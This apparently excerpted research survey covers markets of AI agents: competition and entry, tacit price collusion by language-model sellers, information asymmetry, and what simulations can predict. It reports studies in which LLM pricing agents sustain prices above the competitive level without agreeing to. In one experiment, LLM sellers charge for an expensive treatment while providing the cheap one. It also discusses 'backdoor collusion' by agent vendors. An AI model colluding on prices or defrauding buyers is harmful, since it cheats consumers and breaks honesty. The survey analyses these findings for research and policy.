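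Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Agents could come and go, while debts, warranties and assets stayed with the A-corp. The researchers expect the agents to avoid lawsuits that would drain the A-corp's money, because the agents need that money to buy computing power. Agents that can get computing power elsewhere would have less reason to protect the A-corp's money.

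An A-corp can pay damages only from what it owns. If people could set one up cheaply, take deposits and let it fail, they could use A-corps as disposable names. The law would require identifiable owners, which makes repeated fraud easier to trace. But Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so a customer of an A-corp with no assets might still recover nothing if its owner had taken reasonable care.

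## Does easy entry keep agent markets competitive?

Easy entry lets cheats return under new names, but it should also let honest newcomers challenge sellers that charge too much. Economists have a standard argument that this competition keeps prices close to cost.

### The textbook argument

Suppose four translation agents share 100 jobs a day. Each job costs a seller 1 euro in computing, each seller also pays 10 euros a day in overheads, and all four charge 3 euros. With 25 jobs each, they make a profit of 40 euros a day. The argument then has four steps:

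1. The profit attracts a fifth seller, which offers the same service for 2.50 euros.
2. Customers move to the newcomer, and the other four cut their prices to win them back.
3. The price keeps falling as long as a seller can undercut the others and still make money. At 1.50 euros, five sellers with 20 jobs each just cover their costs.
4. A sixth seller would lose money at that price, so entry stops.

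*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) defines a competitive industry by the same end point, where active firms break even and no newcomer could enter at a profit.

The argument works only if sunk costs, which a seller can't recover if it leaves, are low. Buyers also have to notice the newcomer, and the newcomer has to compete on price instead of charging what existing sellers charge. If every newcomer charges 3 euros too, entry continues until 20 sellers have five jobs each and just break even. Customers still pay the same high price, but no seller makes a profit because the money that used to be profit now covers 20 sets of overheads.

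### High prices without an agreement

When sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, economists call it tacit collusion. Competition law generally doesn't cover it, because a violation requires an agreement.

A Q-learning program is a simple learning program that tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of the profit each brings in each situation, and gradually favours the most profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that this early research made restrictive assumptions, including that no sellers enter or leave the market.

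Real markets also provide some evidence. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports continuing dispute over how far self-learning programs threaten other markets.

Many economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning to set prices, because it needs long training and competitors can exploit it in the meantime. Language models avoid both problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperation. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, but still above that level,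 when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happens. They rewound a market to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so reasoning about price wars is at least part of the cause. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, which the original experiment used. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), prices rose above the competitive level when two language models chose how much to produce, but stayed close to it when one model faced a program that always made the most profitable response.

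More sellers can make high prices harder to maintain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on markets with two to five sellers, all using the model DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But all the sellers in each market were present from the start, so the experiments did not test entry. Five sellers that start together may behave differently from a group in which three newcomers join two sellers that have already settled on a high price.

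The sellers' choice of model also matters. Lee put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as possible. Each kind of market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' joint profit, was 2.05. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

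| Sellers | Position between competitive and monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because their prices often drifted so high that customers left. A regulator that looked only at profits might have mistaken these low earnings for a sign of fierce competition. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices either. Gemini opened with the highest price, 3.00, and tended to settle highest. This held prices up and let the others charge slightly less, so on average Gemini earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers that followed it.

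A newcomer can rent the same model as the incumbents, which makes it more likely to set prices the way they do. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", where a developer sells many firms an agent that succeeds because it keeps prices high. No firm would need to ask for this, since each would be buying the most profitable agent.

The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of sellers with identical goods, where the cheaper seller made every sale. Agents could sustain high prices when they set a price each round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. Their prices moved towards the competitive level when they saw only a summary and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how often to use each price.

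### What happens when a rival arrives?

All of these language-model experiments kept the same sellers throughout each run. In one version of the 2020 Q-learning study, though, one seller entered and left the market at random. That version can test whether high prices survive interruptions, but not whether high profits attract rivals, because the seller's entry did not depend on profit.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes closest to an entry experiment with language models. Two sellers run by DeepSeek-V3.1 charged 1.73 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Garra then added a third seller that drew a random price near 1.47 each round. The two agents' average price fell to 1.33, below the new competitive price of 1.38. Their average price was above the competitive price in all seven runs without the third seller and in none with it.

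But this third seller wasn't trying to make a profit, so it would never raise its price to match the others. A real entrant might, especially if it used the same model. These seven short runs with one model show that a rival that doesn't follow the pattern can break it, but they don't show whether real entrants would follow it.

Undercutting can be very profitable. In Lee's market, a seller that drops its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while three rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34. The rivals may not react. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers answered a new undercut with a price cut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. This makes entry attractive, but it also means that a newcomer can profit by pricing just below the incumbents without forcing them to lower their prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models facing a program that simply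 undercuts can set a high price for it to follow, which keeps both sellers' prices well above cost.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how far one independent seller can lower prices. In its model, prices run from 0 to 1, production costs nothing and the cheapest seller takes the whole market. One of N sellers abandons the agents' pricing pattern and learns its prices with no regret, as the delivery agents learned their routes. If that seller's profit had been at or below the median, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N. This upper limit is 0.60 with four sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100.

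The bound no longer holds if the other agents know which seller has left the pattern and adapt to that seller. In an open market they might well know, because a newcomer has a new name. But several independent sellers can lower the price whatever the others do. Collina and colleagues prove that M of them bring it down to at most about M/e^(M−1), which is about 0.09 for five sellers.

However, sellers can take a long time to learn competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues found that simple programs that learn only from their own profits need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. For sellers that change prices once a minute, this takes between ten weeks and 19 years. Programs that can also use rivals' prices to calculate what every other price would have earned settle within 10,000 rounds, or about a week. While the slower programs were still learning,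 language models competing against them earned more, so a newcomer that learns by trial and error could run out of money before it affects the market.

### When sellers know more than buyers

Price competition protects buyers less when they can't judge what they are getting. A car owner, for example, may not know whether the car needed a new gearbox or only a new cable. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

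Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solution is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets 1.6. Sellers post a price for each treatment, and in the basic version they can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

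A buyer that expects this fraud has an even chance of getting a solution. That chance is worth 5 on average, so the buyer should stay out if the higher price is above 3.40. In single-round markets, sellers without special instructions asked for about 8, and those told to maximise their own payoff asked for about 7. No buyers came, although a price of 3 would have left both sides better off. Trade resumed when a rule forced sellers to solve every problem. It also resumed when the researchers told sellers to maximise their combined payoff with the buyer, but those sellers charged so little that they lost money.

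In markets that lasted 16 rounds, competition lowered prices, and when sellers were self-interested, nearly all buyers took part from the fourth round. But these sellers still almost always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, and buyers kept coming back. Buyers who could recognise these sellers by name earned a total of $55, but would have made $102 by staying out. With sellers that had no special instructions, recognisable names instead raised buyers' earnings, so reputation had no consistent effect.

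A few sellers drew most of the buyers. In a typical version, each seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers in a round, compared with 1.5 in an earlier experiment with people. Buyers paid an average of 4.66, compared with 5.35 for people. Erlei and Meub link the concentration to the buyers' focus on price, since buyers that all look for the cheapest offer choose the same seller.

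The experiment measured concentration within each round, so a different seller could have led each time. The same four sellers stayed for all 16 rounds, so no newcomer could try to take the leader's customers. The experiment therefore shows that agents can concentrate their purchases even when no dominant seller has a lasting advantage, but it doesn't show whether such an advantage would develop.

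### What protects incumbents?

Reputation can make entry expensive even when opening an account is free, because buyers distrust newcomers. Suppose a newcomer has to give up 300 euros of profit before buyers trust it. To recover that loss, it then needs to earn at least 3 euros a day if it expects to stay for another 100 days, or 30 euros a day if it expects to stay for only ten. Incumbents can keep profits just below the level newcomers need without attracting any, so high turnover may protect incumbents by giving newcomers less time to recover their costs.

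This problem already affects job sites for AI agents, such as ClawGig. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), entry is cheap on these sites, but clients struggle to identify good agents that haven't yet built up a work history. On a site for human freelancers, a popular translator eventually runs out of hours, and newcomers get some of the remaining work. The owner of a popular agent can run as many copies as they can pay for, so newcomers may get no work.

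Large firms may also become more productive. In an example from Imas and colleagues, output per worker is highest in a firm with 1.75/(1 − y) − 1 workers, where y measures how well the workers coordinate. The best size is six workers if y is 0.75 and 34 if y is 0.95. Once y passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, and one giant firm can serve the market even though entry is free and firms only break even. Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios and note that today's AI agents still coordinate poorly. They also assume that firms take prices as given, which is hard to justify for a seller with no rivals.

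Better negotiating agents could also give incumbents an advantage. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who modelled negotiations between agents in consumer markets and found that some agents can do systematically better than others. If the difference comes from a model that anyone can rent, newcomers can match it. Incumbents gain a lasting advantage only from something that rivals can't buy, such as a private model or records of thousands of past negotiations. Hadfield and Koh describe how this advantage could grow as a firm uses the data its agents produce to improve every copy of them.

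Whoever controls the buyer's assistant may have the greatest advantage. A traveller who asks Booking.com's Lola for a room depends on which hotels Booking.com chooses to show. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market with six sellers, a platform and one AI agent that shops for all the consumers. The platform decides how much sellers' bids affect the ranking, and the sellers decide how far to tailor their descriptions to influence the agent. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the platform and the sellers each learn to exploit the agent's biases, and their strategies reinforce each other without any agreement between them. Even a newcomer with a better product would then have to pay for a high ranking or manipulate the agent to be seen.

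Incumbents can also deter newcomers by cutting prices very quickly. In the translation example, a newcomer that charges 2.50 euros and wins all 100 jobs makes 140 euros on its first day, which more than covers an entry cost of 100 euros. But if the incumbents cut their prices to 1.50 euros within minutes, it never recovers that cost. A newcomer that expects this will stay away, and the incumbents can go on charging 3 euros. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, includes the suggestion that pricing software could identify newcomers and offer discounts only to their likely customers, which would make this response cheaper for incumbents. The suggestion rests on informal reasoning, and incumbents may not respond at all, since Lee's sellers often ignored a rival's lower price.

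### How assistants could weaken incumbents

AI assistants could also make it much easier for newcomers to find customers. Hadfield and Koh expect personal shopping agents to research the market and check prices on their own, which would greatly reduce the effort of buying. Many people stay with a familiar hotel or insurer because looking for another takes an evening. If an assistant can compare 50 offers in a few seconds, an unknown seller with a better price has a chance at every purchase.

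If most buyers choose the cheapest offer, as buyers roughly did in Erlei and Meub's experiment, a newcomer that undercuts the leader can take most of the market at once. Concentration would then be high at any moment, but the leader would have to keep its price low to keep its lead.

Assistants might even bargain by refusing to recommend expensive products. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an assistant deliberately biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. An assistant with a million users can do this if it works for them and not for the seller, but an individual shopper can't, because one lost sale hardly matters to a large seller.

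But public prices also help sellers keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices. In two-seller experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the price increase fell from 22% to 7% when one seller had less data about the market. Assistants that request private quotes might therefore lower prices more than assistants that read public price lists, as long as they can still compare enough offers.

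### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Neither the number of sellers nor their market shares can settle the question. Most sellers in x402's main catalogue had earned almost nothing, so many of them put no pressure on anyone's prices. A seller with 80% of a market may be protected from rivals, or it may be the cheapest this week. What happens after a change is more informative:

| Change | If incumbents are protected | If buyers switch easily |
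|---|---|---|
| A newcomer offers the same quality for less | Few buyers move | Most buyers move quickly |
| The leading seller raises its price | It keeps most of its customers | It loses them |
| Several profit-seeking sellers enter | Prices stay well above cost | Prices fall towards cost |
| Buyers change to an assistant with a different owner | They also change sellers, at the same prices and quality | They mostly buy from the same sellers |

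To observe these changes, researchers would need records of the offers that assistants considered as well as those they accepted. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether assistants rejected a newcomer's offer or never saw it. They would also need to know sellers' costs, because a price that stays the same after entry may already have been competitive.

A laboratory market could provide cleaner evidence. Outside firms would see the incumbents' profits and decide each round whether to pay an entry fee, and firms that ran out of money would leave. Researchers could compare newcomers that use the incumbents' model with newcomers that use a different one, and repeat the experiment with assistants that the leading seller controls. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes simulated marketplaces for studying entry, dominance and switching costs, and notes that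 researchers have hardly begun to apply the theory of market entry to AI agents.

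## How well can simulations predict the aggregate outcome?

Researchers can build a small market of AI agents, run it and record what happens. How much they learn about a real market depends on what they want to predict. Suppose a city's tourism office wants to know how AI assistants will affect hotel prices next August. It could ask for any of three things:

- The exact path of the market, such as the average room price on each day of the month.
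- The range of likely outcomes, such as the chance that the average price goes above 150 euros.
- The direction in which a rule change would move the market, such as whether a booking fee for agents would make prices steadier.

One simulation of August gives one possible path, and the real August could depart from it on the first day. Researchers have to simulate the same market many times and count the outcomes to estimate their range. To find the direction of a new rule's effect, they have to run the simulation many times with the rule and many times without it. The direction is often easier to predict than the path or the range, because a simulation that overstates every price by 20 euros can still correctly predict the effect of a fee.

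### A market with a known answer

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that people who knew only their own costs or values soon traded close to the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of Smith's experiments with language models.

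Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The most each buyer should pay ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps, as did the least each seller should accept. Supply equals demand at $2.00 with six trades, which together are worth $7.50 to the traders. Every agent knew its own limit and the history of offers. The researchers ran ten markets for each model, each lasting five rounds of up to 300 turns. In the table, price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage.

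| Traders | Average price, round 1 to round 5 | Trades per round | Price spread, round 1 to round 5 | Share of possible gains in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | $1.80 to $2.03 | 5–7 | 11.8% to 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 to $2.13 | 5.5–6.2 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 to $2.24 | 3.3–5.4 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 to $1.82 | 2.2–3.8 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |

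Only GPT-5.4 mini steadily approached the equilibrium, as people did. The GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time and rarely accepted a deal until the gap between bid and asking price had almost closed. Many rounds ended before the agents had made all the profitable trades, and in the worst round they realised only 36% of the possible gains, or $2.70. Some of this loss comes from the 300-turn limit, since a longer round might have allowed more trades.

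Supply and demand alone would have predicted the average price fairly well, since it stayed between $1.82 and $2.33 in every round for every model. They would have predicted the number of trades poorly, because that depended on how patiently each model haggled. The human figures come from a single group, so they don't show how much groups of people differ.

Struski and colleagues also argue that if agents can miss the competitive price without colluding, a price above it is weaker evidence of tacit collusion than it would be among people.

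### Why results for single models don't add up

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market where forecasts drive the price. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more when they are accurate. The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 60. The price in each period is

(average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

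If the agents expect a higher price, the price rises. The researchers counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

They first tested 15 models in markets that each contained six copies of a single model. Four models formed bubbles in every run, ten never did, and Qwen3-32B formed them in 40% of its runs. An observer could easily conclude from this that each model has a fixed tendency to form or avoid bubbles.

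The researchers then put six different models in one market. On their own, two of these models always formed bubbles and four never did. The researchers ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random draws. Bubbles formed in 26 runs. In six of these, the first half of the run (25 periods) was fairly calm, so a calm first half did not guarantee that the market would stay calm.

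The other four models must have joined in the bubble, because if they had kept forecasting 60, the two bubble-forming models would each have had to forecast 816 to lift the price to 300. To test how this happens, Saxena and colleagues placed one other model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which forms bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both started by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. Gemini reasoned about what the others would forecast and earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles took an average of 6.1 periods to form with Gemini in the market, 6.6 with Qwen alone and 9.2 with GPT-5 Mini.

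A model's behaviour is therefore partly a response to the other participants, and a test with copies of itself measures only its response to those copies. The pricing experiments also suggest this. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, the price depended on whether a language model's rival was a simple program or another language model. In Lee's experiment, profits in the market with one of each of the four models were far below the average for the four single-model markets.

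Repeated runs can still give a useful range. Based on 50 runs, the mixed market has a 52% chance of forming a bubble, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Three runs would have been much less informative, because there is a one in four chance that all three would end the same way. Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six different models, and these variable results come from it. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model formed bubbles every time, so a mixture isn't always unpredictable.

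### Outcomes near a threshold

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) offers one explanation for why some markets give the same result in every run while others don't. In its experiment, 20 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly chose among 16 positions numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 gave a bonus that represented what an overseer wants. Other positions gave an ordinary reward, which was highest at position 12. Agents also earned a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian ran each of nine combinations of bonus and reward eight times, for 72 runs in total.

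The agents almost never spread out. When the bonus was higher than the top reward, all 20 went to position 0 in all eight runs. When it was much lower, they gathered at or near position 12. But when the bonus was 6 and the top reward 8.4, seven runs ended with an average position between 10 and 14.6, and one ended at 0.3. These eight runs had identical rules, and small random differences early in a run may have decided where the group went.

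The average over those eight runs is 10.6. As a point forecast, this would have been wrong by at most 4 positions in seven runs and by more than 10 in the eighth. A forecast with two outcomes, one likely and one unlikely, describes such a system better. But eight runs are too few to estimate the odds precisely, and the true chance of the rarer outcome could be anywhere from below 1% to about 50%.

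A threshold can also mislead people about the direction of an effect. When Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5, the average position moved from 10.6 to 12.1, further from the target. The bonus was still below the top reward, so this movement was probably due to chance. When Qian cut the top reward from 8.4 to 2.4, all eight runs ended at position 0. This doesn't show that cutting rewards works better than raising bonuses, because the cut was far larger than the raise. But someone who compared the bonus with the top reward would have predicted the direction of the cut's effect without running a simulation.

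These agents had nothing to buy or sell, and all of them ran the same model. A population of agents with different aims might have many small thresholds and so shift more gradually.

### Testing rule changes in a running marketplace

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, an experimental marketplace that is closer to a working economy. It has 25 agents from five model families, and each agent specialises in one of five fields. Every round, each agent receives two tasks that it must hire another agent to do. The others submit sealed bids, the buyer chooses one, and the winner does the work with real software tools. The buyer then judges the result and pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price. The payment goes on both parties' records.

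After 24 rounds, the trading agents had 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did their own tasks. About 42% of transactions ended in a dispute. The wealth figure depends on how generously the researchers set the rewards, so it is not a forecast for real markets. They set the basic reward at five times the usual cost of the work, with more for harder tasks, and then multiplied rewards and working costs by ten to represent larger jobs. Without the tenfold increase, the gains from trading did not cover the cost of deciding what to trade, and the market collapsed.

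Diagon is more useful for studying the direction of a rule change's effects, some of which are surprising. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell from 86% to 67% of the total, which wasted some of the gains from specialisation. Instructions to be honest led to more disputes, because honest buyers complained about poor work. In the standard market, a copy of the wealthiest agent replaces the poorest every six rounds. Replacing three agents every three rounds instead made every measure worse.

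However, Liu and colleagues ran each rule change only once. They considered this sufficient because three runs of the standard market gave similar results, with dispute rates of 40–44% and average wealth between $154 and $177. But in Qian's experiment, some settings gave identical results every time while others varied between runs, so stable results under the old rules do not guarantee stable results under new ones. The statistical tests compare individual agents, but the 25 agents in a market share its history, so they are not independent observations. Trade between families fell by enough that the direction of the effect is probably right, but the smaller effects need more runs. Results can also depend on the length of a run. When the researchers extended the market to 48 rounds, disputes rose after round 24, where the standard runs had stopped.

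### Forecasts that change the market

Unlike a weather forecast, a price forecast can influence the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can be performative even if it is never made public. An agent that trades on its own forecast affects the prices on which its developer will later retrain it.

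Suppose a service forecasts Saturday's room price, and travellers' assistants book elsewhere if the forecast is high. The actual price is

180 − 0.5 × forecast

If the service forecast a price of 120 euros, the price would be 120. If it starts with a forecast of 100, the price is 130. It retrains on this result and forecasts 130, and the price is 115. It then forecasts 115, and the price is 122.50. Later forecasts settle at 120.

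If assistants respond three times as strongly, the price is 300 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 120 would still come true, but the service's forecasts never reach it. Starting from 100, they go to 150, then 75, then 187.50, each further from 120 than the last.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how far outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the penalty for errors curves, and β is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes. For a single forecast with squared errors, γ and β are equal, so the condition is met when a 1 euro change in the forecast moves the price by less than 1 euro. Above that limit, retraining can fail to settle. The two-hotel example had a similar limit on how strongly assistants could respond to prices.

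Sometimes no forecast can come true, because people respond to the forecast itself. Suppose AI assistants send all their users to a bar unless it is forecast to be more than half full, in which case they send none. The bar is empty after a high forecast and full after a low one, so a forecasting service that retrains each night alternates between the two. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a forecaster can always avoid this cycle by choosing at random among several models, however people respond. The models can come from any learning method that has no regret in the long run, and the result extends to several forecasters at once.

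But a stable forecast can still be inaccurate. The bar's forecaster could choose at random between "just under half full" and "just over half full". Every forecast would be wrong by about half the bar's capacity, but there would be no reason to retrain because no fixed forecast would have done better on the same nights.

In a prediction market, the price serves as a public forecast of some event. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 such markets with human traders. The effect was still present after 60 days, so a published forecast can influence later forecasts. The experiment does not show that the shifted prices changed the events themselves.

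Past data can't reveal this feedback if nobody was acting on the forecasts when the data was collected. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves this and shows that the feedback can reverse a ranking of models. In one example, a bold model uses a trading signal at full strength and a cautious model uses it at a quarter strength. On historical data, the bold model's average squared error is 0.25 and the cautious model's is 0.81. When trades based on a forecast push the price the other way, the bold model's advantage shrinks as more money is traded on its forecasts. At the highest level of adoption in the example, its error is 2.07 and the cautious model's is 0.42.

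The remedy is to vary the action at random. The hotel service could add 5 euros to its forecast on randomly chosen Saturdays. If prices on those days were 2.50 euros lower than on the others, it would know it was in the first, stable case. Many tests of trading agents still lack more basic safeguards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems and found that a proper separation in time between training and test data was reported for only 50, and explicit trading costs for only 47.

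### Why a test market goes stale

The theorem by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the same model always produces the same response. In an open market, the participants keep changing. If a new company's assistants are three times as sensitive to forecasts and replace the old ones, the hotel service moves from the stable case to the unstable one without any change to its own software.

Market conditions can have a similar effect. In *REFLEX*, Nagarajan and Ashok (2026) developed a way for bond dealers to estimate, from their own trading records, how close they are to the point where retraining becomes self-reinforcing. Using 36 years of market data, they calculated that the safety margin in a crisis is less than a quarter as large as in calm periods. A dealer that tested its model only in calm periods would therefore overestimate how stable the model is in a crisis.

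New models are another reason to repeat a test. Karten and colleagues found that bankruptcies in The Crash depended heavily on which model set the prices. In the asset market, replacing one Qwen agent in six with GPT-5 Mini made bubbles take 40% longer to form. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. Saxena and colleagues found that several models could identify the original 2008 experiment from its instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes mentioned the pricing formula, which nobody had given it. The results of repeating a well-known experiment may therefore partly reflect what a model learned about it in training.

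Simulations could include some of these changes by letting participants come and go, but few do. In *Market-Bench* (2026), sellers bid for stock and then set prices, and the simulation checks for bankruptcy at each step. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025), which simulates trade in datasets, also lets newcomers enter.

| Simulation | Entry | Exit | New trading links |
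|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | None | None | All trade goes through one shared list of offers |
| Asset market in *Machine Spirits* | None | None | None; agents see only the price |
| Qian's population study | None | None | No trade |
| The Crash | None | Firms, by bankruptcy | Customers see a random selection of firms |
| *Market-Bench* | New buyers at each step, no new sellers | Sellers, by bankruptcy | Buyers consider a random selection of sellers |
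| Diagon | Copies of the wealthiest agent | The poorest agent, every six rounds | Agents choose freely |
| Data marketplace | Up to 50 newcomers per step | Buyers and sellers | Newcomers can trade with existing participants |

The data marketplace is the most open of these. It starts with ten buyers and five sellers, and a seller leaves if it sells nothing for ten steps. The number of newcomers depends on recent trade. The formula adds about two per step when there has been no recent trade and 25 after 100 transactions. But the researchers chose this formula, so any growth in the market partly reflects their assumption. Real firms would decide whether to enter based on the profits on offer. In Diagon, every newcomer is a copy of an agent already there, so the market never gains a new kind of model.

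None of these simulations allows outside firms with different models to enter the market when they expect to profit. Lee and colleagues similarly find that economic simulations in general are small and constrained. Researchers can therefore use existing experiments to estimate the range of outcomes for a fixed set of agents, but not yet for an open market.

### Can statistical regularities make up for this?

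An insurer can predict the number of claims quite well without knowing which drivers will crash. Perhaps a market's averages are similarly predictable, even though the behavior of its individual agents isn't.

Some averages were stable in the experiments. Prices in the double auction stayed fairly close to $2.00, and Diagon's dispute rate hardly varied across three runs. Qian also ran a betting market in which three agents received the same clue, two of them with errors. The agent with the accurate clue ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. In a related test, differences in how fast agents' wealth would grow closely matched differences in how much they knew, although this partly follows from the arithmetic of a shared betting pool.

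But the insurer relies on two conditions that an agent market may not meet. The first is that drivers mostly crash independently of one another, whereas copies of a model share errors and agents can act on one another's mistakes. The second is that the insurer averages over thousands of drivers in the same year. The 52% for the mixed asset market comes from many simulated versions of one market, but a real market runs only once and either has a bubble or doesn't. More runs would only make the estimate of how often bubbles form more precise. The 52% would be a sensible basis for deciding how much money to keep in reserve, but not for predicting whether a bubble will form.

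The other condition is that next year's drivers resemble this year's. A steady average can hide changes among the participants. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) uses a simulated market where half of the traders have adopted AI to test whether stable price accuracy means that their forecasting rules have stopped changing. When the simulation refitted the rules on fresh data, only four of 12 measures could be confirmed to stay within 1% of their earlier values, so the rules may still have been changing while accuracy held steady.

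Chance can also upset a prediction that looks certain. In another of Qian's betting markets, two agents with identical information should have ended with equal wealth. They did in only two of the four usable runs, because the agents often bet everything and one unlucky bet could ruin an agent permanently.

A pattern is more likely to persist when newcomers arrive if the reason for it doesn't depend on who they are. For example, the welfare guarantees under turnover hold for any sequence of newcomers, as long as everyone learns well enough and turnover stays within the limits. Diagon's dispute rate has no such explanation, and it had already begun to rise when the researchers ran the market for longer.

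## How can a market be steered when no one controls it?

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy's totals are steady because people keep making new arrangements, as when one supplier steps in for another that fails to deliver. This differs from an insurer's total claims, which are steady because many independent accidents average out.

These adjustments depend on knowledge that no central authority has. A hotel manager knows that the lift is broken and that a wedding party may cancel. Such details rarely reach a planner, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions, and that they can get most of the other information they need from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of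 them know why the price rose.

AI assistants weaken one part of this argument, because a company whose assistants plan holidays for a million people collects details that used to stay in those people's heads. But the company has these details only for its own users, and they go out of date as users change their plans. Prices also become less informative if sellers tacitly collude to keep them high, or if thousands of copies of one model make the same mistake about a product.

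### Coordination still needs rules

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) opposed central direction of the economy but thought markets needed rules. He distinguished a permanent framework of laws, within which individuals decide what to produce, from an authority that directs production. A market may still need someone to decide which contracts are binding, even if no one needs to decide who trades with whom.

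In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small economy in which this difference is easy to see. Its agents solve problems together, and none manages the others. Each agent has a condition for when it may act, instructions for what to do, a fixed bid and some wealth. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose condition is met takes the next action. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward.

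Suppose a planning agent bids 2 and acts first, a calculating agent bids 5 and acts second, and a correct answer earns 8. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the calculator, and the calculator pays 5 and receives 8, so each gains 3. If the answer is wrong, the planner still gains 3 but the calculator loses 5. After enough bad plans the calculator goes bankrupt, and the planner loses its customer.

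All agents also pay a regular rent. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and adds new ones. Some of the new agents are corrected versions of the bankrupt ones, and others are slightly altered copies of the wealthiest.

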